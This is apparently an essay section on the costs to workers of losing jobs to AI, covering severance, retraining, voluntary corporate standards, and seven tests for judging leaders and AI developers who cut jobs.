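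### What losing a job costs

How much displaced workers lose depends on their earnings over many years, not just on how long they are unemployed. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, uses Pennsylvania records from 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who left sharply shrinking companies after at least six years there with workers who kept their jobs. Several years after leaving, the displaced workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Losses were large even among those who found new jobs at similar companies.

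In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much men lost in earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff. The men were aged 50 or younger and had worked for at least three years at an employer with 50 or more staff. With future losses discounted at 5 percent a year, they lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 percent.

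These estimates depend on the comparison group. Pawel Krolikowski showed in 2018 that comparing displaced workers only with people who stay employed throughout can overstate the loss, because most workers face some risk of losing a job later. In his data, accounting for that risk reduced the long-run loss from about 25 percent to 5 percent. Davis and von Wachter required their comparison group to keep their jobs for only a few years, so the problem probably affects their results less.

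Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. For *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to deaths up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

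Many of these men lost their jobs when Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing, and some probably lost health insurance too. But losing insurance cannot be the whole explanation, because Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found in 2012 that men in Denmark, which has public health care, were also more likely to die after their workplaces closed.

Evidence on how earlier automation affected workers is mixed. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work, but existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work a decade later. James Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch workers whose employers invested heavily in automation lost only about a tenth of a year's pay in total over five years. That figure is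 an average across all existing staff, most of whom kept their jobs, so it does not show that those who lost theirs suffered little.

### How much of the loss severance covers

Suppose Tolland gives Ferris 20 weeks' pay, the minimum that Block gave its US staff in February. That comes to about $34,600. The table compares it with Davis and von Wachter's two averages.

| National unemployment when Ferris loses his job | Average loss in years' pay | Loss on a $90,000 salary | Share that severance covers |
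|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | 1.4 | $126,000 | 27% |
| Above 8 percent | 2.8 | $252,000 | 14% |

Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, so the first row is the better guide for now. To cover the whole loss, Tolland would have to pay Ferris for about 73 weeks. If Ferris also received $600 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, he would have about $50,200 in total, which is 40 percent of the smaller loss and 20 percent of the larger one.

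Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Ferris might find an equally good job within a month and end up better off, or he might do worse than the workers in these studies if AI reduces demand for claims handlers everywhere. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in people's old occupations required skills they lacked, so they moved into lower-paid work. The data predate today's AI, but a claims handler whose skills every insurer can replace would face the same problem.

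### Who should pay for the rest

The reasons for the wage loss help to show who should pay for it. Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009. They attributed more than half of the fall in wages to the loss of a good match between worker and employer, and only 17 percent to leaving an employer that paid everyone well. In Germany, however, Johannes Schmieder, von Wachter and Jörg Heining found that moving to lower-paying employers explained a much larger share of the loss.

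If the Washington results applied to Ferris, more than $63,000 of his $126,000 loss would come from losing a job that suited him unusually well. Tolland has a strong duty to share that part of the loss, because he and the company developed that fit together and the company chose to end it. A payment of $63,000 would equal about 36 weeks of his salary. Tolland has less responsibility for the fall in claims handlers' pay across the industry, since no single insurer caused it. These shares are too uncertain to set an exact payment, but based on them, 20 weeks' salary seems low for someone who has worked at a profitable company for 15 years.

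Some companies could afford to compensate workers for their whole loss. Brackley, the invented software company, saves $100 million a year by dismissing 1,000 people. If they each earned $90,000 and lost 1.4 years' pay, compensating them fully would cost $126 million, or about 15 months of savings. If Brackley's chief executive thinks this would make the layoffs unprofitable, she may be less confident than she says that the software will keep producing those savings.

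Penhale, the translation agency that is running out of money, could not pay nearly that much. A system that relied only on employers would therefore give the least to workers at failing companies. The state can also spread the cost of a recession, which roughly doubles the average loss but is not any one employer's fault. Only public programmes can help the graduates whom companies never hire.

Employers can still bear part of the cost when laid-off workers receive public support. In the United States, companies that lay off more people generally pay higher unemployment-insurance taxes, though caps limit the increase. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued that employers should pay a layoff tax roughly equal to the benefits their former workers receive, so that they take the public cost into account. In Sweden, many employers pay a small percentage of their payroll into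 job security councils, which help dismissed workers find new jobs. Because many employers contribute, workers can get help even if their own company goes bankrupt.

Maitland would object that workers pay for these schemes through lower wages, and compulsory severance can also discourage hiring. Both effects are real, but neither justifies leaving the whole loss with Ferris. A loss spread across many workers' wages is easier to bear than a sudden loss of $126,000, and workers can rarely buy private insurance against losing a job to automation.

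Wage insurance could fill part of the gap. A US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade used to pay those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work faster and earned more in the long run. Ferris would have been too young to qualify, and $10,000 is only 8 percent of his expected loss.

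### Retraining and redeployment

Companies and governments often offer retraining instead of money. In a large US trial of public employment services in 28 areas, researchers randomly assigned jobseekers to basic help, advice from a counsellor, or advice plus access to funding for training. Advice raised earnings. Adding funding for training did not raise them further over the next 30 months, although many people without the funding found training elsewhere, and some courses take longer than that to raise earnings.

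Programmes that train people for jobs in a particular industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Participants' earnings rose by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the most successful programmes. But the programmes chose applicants carefully and mainly served people on low wages, who have more to gain than a claims handler on $90,000.

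Longer courses can help displaced workers, but they are expensive. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 2005 that a year at a community college raised the long-term earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. If Ferris could take a $70,000 job now instead, a 9 percent raise would be worth $6,300 a year, and he would need about 11 years to make up the year's pay he missed, even if the course were free. A company that offers him retraining should therefore also pay him while he studies.

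The benefits may also fade. Hyman (2018) studied the trade programme that offered workers retraining and longer unemployment benefits, and compared applicants assigned to more lenient officials with those assigned to stricter ones. Workers accepted into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. If AI changes jobs quickly, workers may need to retrain more than once.

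Moving Ferris to another job at Tolland could preserve more of what he has learned. Geoffrey Tate and Liu Yang found in 2015 that workers at US companies with several lines of business lost less pay when they changed industries than workers on the open market did. But companies choose whom to move, and may pick people who would have done well anyway. Randomised trials provide little evidence on redeployment.

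In 2023 Reuters reported that Ingka, the largest operator of IKEA stores, had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior-design advisers while a chatbot took over many customer queries. Large-scale redeployment is therefore possible, but the number trained does not show how many stayed or what they earned.

Redeployment works only if the company has useful work to offer. Tolland could let Ferris try a job investigating suspected fraud for three months, at his old salary, and still give him full severance if it did not work out. Without that guarantee, he might be afraid of losing the $34,600 and refuse a job that would have suited him.

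## By what standards can a leader's conduct be judged?

Tolland's chief executive could have obeyed every law, paid Ferris generously and still handled the job cuts badly, for example by dismissing people before anyone had tested the software. Governments, international organisations and the Vatican have published corporate standards that go beyond the law. Few deal directly with AI replacing workers, but they offer a starting point for judging her.

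### What the published standards ask

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They cover every company but are not legally binding. Under them, a company should identify how it might violate people's rights, prevent those violations and help repair any harm. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains how the principles apply to buying and using AI.

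A lawful layoff does not normally violate human rights, so the principles are more useful against a company that uses AI to pick out union members for dismissal. No tribunal enforces them. Workers can write to the Working Group, which can question a company but cannot order it to do anything.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, deals more directly with job losses. Its *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023) recommend that a company planning changes with major effects on employment give workers' representatives reasonable notice and work with them to limit the harm. Where circumstances allow, management should ideally give this notice before its final decision. These recommendations apply whatever the cause, so they cover mass layoffs due to AI.

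The guidelines are voluntary for companies, but each participating government must set up an office called a National Contact Point to hear complaints. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, filing a complaint is easy and does not require a lawyer. If the office accepts a complaint, it offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end, but it cannot award compensation.

Getting a complaint accepted can be hard. In October 2025 a man who had lost his job at an outsourcing business in the Philippines complained about three Australian companies. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) rejected his complaint eight months later, partly because he was pursuing the same dispute before many other bodies. A complaint from a worker who is also suing an employer could be rejected for the same reason. An international union federation waited a year before the UK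 National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025) rejected its complaint about a bank that had financed a hotel company.

Neither case concerned AI job cuts, and there seems to be no published decision on such cuts. Both offices withheld the companies' names. Withholding names is fair to a company facing an unproven accusation, but it removes the publicity that is the main penalty under this system.

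In *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) applies the guidelines to companies that supply, build or use AI. The OECD says these companies should let people comment before making major decisions that may affect them, and should treat AI as "an enhancement to human capability rather than a replacement for human labour". But the guidance offers little practical advice to a company that has decided to replace people anyway.

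In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, complained that the OECD's AI guidance ignored the risks to workers and the importance of collective bargaining. The first complaint goes too far, because the guidance lists hiring and managing workers among potentially high-risk uses of AI and discusses software that an employer uses against union organisers. However, the list does not include replacing staff.

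The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions vote, has a declaration on multinational companies. The edition reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2017) asks companies to plan ahead so that they can offer stable employment, and to give notice of major changes so that both sides can examine the effects together. It also asks governments and companies to provide some income protection for people who lose their jobs.

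ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, says the declaration is voluntary and has no complaints mechanism. A union can ask the ILO what a passage means, normally through its government. A company and a union can also hold talks with the ILO's help if both agree. These talks are confidential, so outsiders would not know whether any had dealt with AI job cuts.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large technology companies, published guidelines on AI and shared prosperity in 2023. They give separate advice to AI developers and deployers, but recommend that both assess how a system will affect jobs, involve workers in the assessment and commit publicly to reducing serious harm. The guidelines are voluntary, and a dismissed worker cannot file a complaint under them.

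Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. The Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reported that he urged AI developers to work for the common good rather than profit. His predecessor, Francis, wrote in 2015 that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work. Francis's standard is more demanding than the others because it counts against replacing workers even when a company does it carefully and pays them well.

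Vatican teaching has moral authority for Catholics but provides no procedure for complaints against companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). His attendance suggests interest but does not commit Anthropic to anything. Neither the encyclical nor the Partnership's guidelines seem to have played a part in any formal dispute over AI job cuts.

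### Seven tests

These standards and the moral arguments about blame and repair suggest seven tests for a leader who replaces workers with AI. Each test has a minimum, and a leader who fails to meet it without a good excuse deserves blame. Doing more than the minimum deserves praise but is not required.

| Test | Minimum duty | Admirable but optional |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the system does the work | Try it on real work, with the people who do that work, before cutting their jobs | Let an outsider check the results |
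| A true account of the cause | Give workers, investors and officials the same honest explanation | Publish the number of jobs cut for each reason |
| Alternatives | Consider slower or smaller cuts, and record why they were unsuitable | Choose a gentler option that costs more |
| Notice and consultation | Hear from staff while the plan can still change | Let staff share in the decision |
| Support | Pay in proportion to the likely loss, as far as the company can afford | Cover the whole loss |
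| Sacrifice at the top | Give up some pay if the cuts correct the leader's own mistake | Give up pay even when nobody made a mistake |
| Later review | Correct mistakes, and say publicly if the original explanation was wrong | Publish a full review, including what happened to the workers |

An emergency can lower some of these minimums, but being short of money does not excuse lying. Penhale, the translation agency with six months of money left, might test its software for two weeks instead of three months and have little severance to offer.

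Most executives have more time than Penhale. McEachran cites a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99 percent of 825 senior executives expected to have to cut staff within two years. An executive who expects cuts that far ahead can usually test the software before making them.

A company can fail to explain job cuts clearly without saying anything false. Monday.com, a software company, linked more than 600 job cuts to a leaner operating model and an "AI-driven growth strategy". One of its chief executives said the decision was not meant to cut costs or replace people with AI. Both statements could be true, but a dismissed worker could not learn from them why that particular job was cut.

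Hoffman (2026), in *We need a new AI vocabulary*, observes that executives talk about AI differently to investors than to employees. She proposes a blunt script in which they admit that most of them will use AI to do the same business with fewer people and higher profits, and that they have no plan for those who lose their jobs. Executives who read it aloud might meet a standard of honesty, but they would still have to show that they had considered alternatives and offered support.

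Anyone judging a leader's layoffs would also need evidence about what the AI can do. Hoffman reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, explained how he chose 1,100 people to lay off. He protected those who build or sell products and made deep cuts among accountants, lawyers, marketers and middle managers. His explanation shows his priorities, but it does not show that AI can do the work of the people he dismissed.

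Consulting staff before the final decision is the minimum standard most likely to worry a listed company, because news of a layoff can move its share price. The company can reduce the risk of a leak by consulting a small group of staff representatives in confidence, as German companies do with works councils. Management need not give the representatives a veto, but it should be willing to change the plan if they find a serious mistake.

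Executives who cut jobs are mostly not obliged to give up pay, because doing so rarely helps the people who lost their jobs. If an executive gives up $300,000, the money would do more good in a fund for dismissed staff than in the company's profits. She has a stronger duty to give something up if she hired too many people and others lost their jobs because of that mistake.

The tests apply less well to a hiring freeze. Sturt's chief executive can test the software, explain the freeze honestly and review it later, but she cannot consult or compensate graduates she never hired. She could consult universities and her professional body instead.

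### Applying the tests to Block and Commonwealth Bank

The public record is enough to answer only some of these questions about Block's February cuts and the 45 jobs that Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut.

| Test | Block | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Not shown. Leaders tried new models, but whether they tested them on specific jobs is unknown | Not met. The bank later admitted that it still needed the jobs |
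| True account | Unclear. How much of the cut was due to AI is unknown | Not met. Whether the bank knew its explanation was wrong is unknown |
| Alternatives | Partly met. Dorsey preferred one large cut to several rounds; whether he considered attrition or retraining is unknown | Unknown |
| Consultation | Apparently not met. Staff learned on the day of the announcement whether they were staying | Unknown before the announcement; the union challenged the plan afterwards |
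| Support | Largely met for US staff. They received at least 20 weeks' pay and six months of health care | Met for those who kept their jobs; terms for those who left are unknown |
| Sacrifice | None known. Whether Dorsey owed one depends on how far the cut corrected his over-hiring | Unknown |
| Review | Partly met. Block rehired a few people, but whether it reviewed its claims about AI is unknown | Largely met. The bank apologised and reversed the cut; whether it published a review is unknown |

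A total score for each company would be misleading, because good severance does not make up for a false explanation, and an apology does not show that the original decision was careful. Block's strongest result is on support. The bank's is on correcting its mistake, though it did so only after its union challenged it.

The tests are also more useful for judging Dorsey than for judging the bank's chief executive. Dorsey made the decision himself. The bank has roughly 50,000 staff, and its chief executive may have known little about a plan to cut 45 jobs. It would be fairer to judge the chief executive by whether he had required managers to test software before replacing people, and whether he changed the procedure after this case.

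An "unknown" should prompt a question rather than count as a pass or a failure. Block could answer several such questions by publishing the detailed note Dorsey wrote for its board, with trade secrets removed. Block's results would look much better if the note compares different plans and describes tests on particular tasks, but critics would have a stronger case if it contains only a target headcount.

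### Tests for the head of an AI developer

The tests have to focus on what Merrow's chief executive controls, because he does not decide whom Tolland dismisses. The OECD distinguishes between causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it through a business relationship. A company contributes if it makes a substantial difference by helping or encouraging someone else to cause the harm.

In an OECD example, a developer sells software for monitoring workers to a company with a record of illegal union-busting, and the company uses it to identify and dismiss people who are organising a union. The developer contributes to the harm because it could have expected this use, left out adequate safeguards and chose a risky customer. But if a university buys the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff, the developer does not contribute to the harm, because it had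 no particular reason to expect this misuse.

By the same reasoning, Merrow would contribute to careless dismissals at Tolland if it had exaggerated what its software could do, and it should then help repair the harm. If it had described the software honestly, it would at most be linked to the harm. Under the rule that the UK National Contact Point quotes, a linked company need not pay for the damage but should use its influence to reduce it.

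The bank in the UK case had little influence because it was a lender with no voting rights. Merrow has more, since it can change its contracts, its advice and its product. Its chief executive therefore has these minimum duties:

- **Evidence:** measure how well the software does customers' real work, and tell them which tasks it does badly.
- **Honesty:** give customers, investors and the public the same account of what it can do now and what it might do later.
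- **Alternatives:** show customers how to use it without dismissing staff, and pay salespeople no extra for a customer's job cuts.
- **Consultation:** hear from workers in the occupations a new product is likely to affect before deciding how to sell it.
- **Review:** check whether the product performed as promised, and correct false claims quickly.

If Merrow sold honestly to careful customers, supporting displaced workers is admirable but optional, and so is any gift from its chief executive's own wealth.

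### Are voluntary standards worth having?

Critics can fairly object that a chief executive can endorse these standards at a conference, ignore them at work and face no penalty. The Business Roundtable's promise shows that signing a commitment may change little, and the two rejected complaints show that the OECD's procedure can be weak.

But voluntary standards have sometimes helped workers. In the late 1970s Badger, an American-owned engineering company, closed its Antwerp office without enough money to pay the severance that Belgian law required. Belgium's government and unions took the case to the OECD under an early version of its guidelines, and Badger's parent company eventually contributed to a settlement. It helped that the workers already had a legal claim and a government willing to press it.

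Standards can also become law. UN experts quoted in ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* say countries are increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation. In the meantime, a board could tie an executive's bonus to the tests, or a union could write them into a contract. Either would let someone question the executive and impose a consequence.

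A second objection is that the tests penalise honest companies. Commonwealth Bank attracted headlines when it admitted its mistake, while a company that makes the same mistake and says nothing may attract none. Critics can reduce this unfairness by treating a company's silence as missing evidence rather than as a pass. They should also judge a company that hides a mistake more harshly than one that corrects it.

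Much of the evidence can stay private as long as someone independent sees it. A board or works council could check the test results and the alternatives without publishing them. This would protect a company from rivals and hostile headlines, although the public would have to trust whoever checked.

The most serious objection is that the tests slow useful change. Brackley expects to save $100 million a year by dismissing 1,000 people, so a three-month trial could cost it $25 million in delayed savings. Suppose that if Brackley dismissed them and the software then failed, lost customers and new recruitment would cost it $100 million. The trial would pay for itself if it had more than a one-in-four chance of preventing that mistake. If the workers' own losses are also counted, at an average of $126,000 each, a chance of about one in nine is enough.

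If Brackley already has strong evidence from a similar office, a long trial may waste money. A delay could also hurt its customers if automation would have lowered the prices they pay. The tests therefore require evidence in proportion to the size of the decision rather than a fixed waiting period. Brackley can consult staff and plan support for them during the trial, so meeting several tests need not take much longer than meeting one.

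AI also improves quickly, so software that fails a trial in January may pass in June. A failed trial is a reason to keep the staff for now and test again rather than give up on automation.
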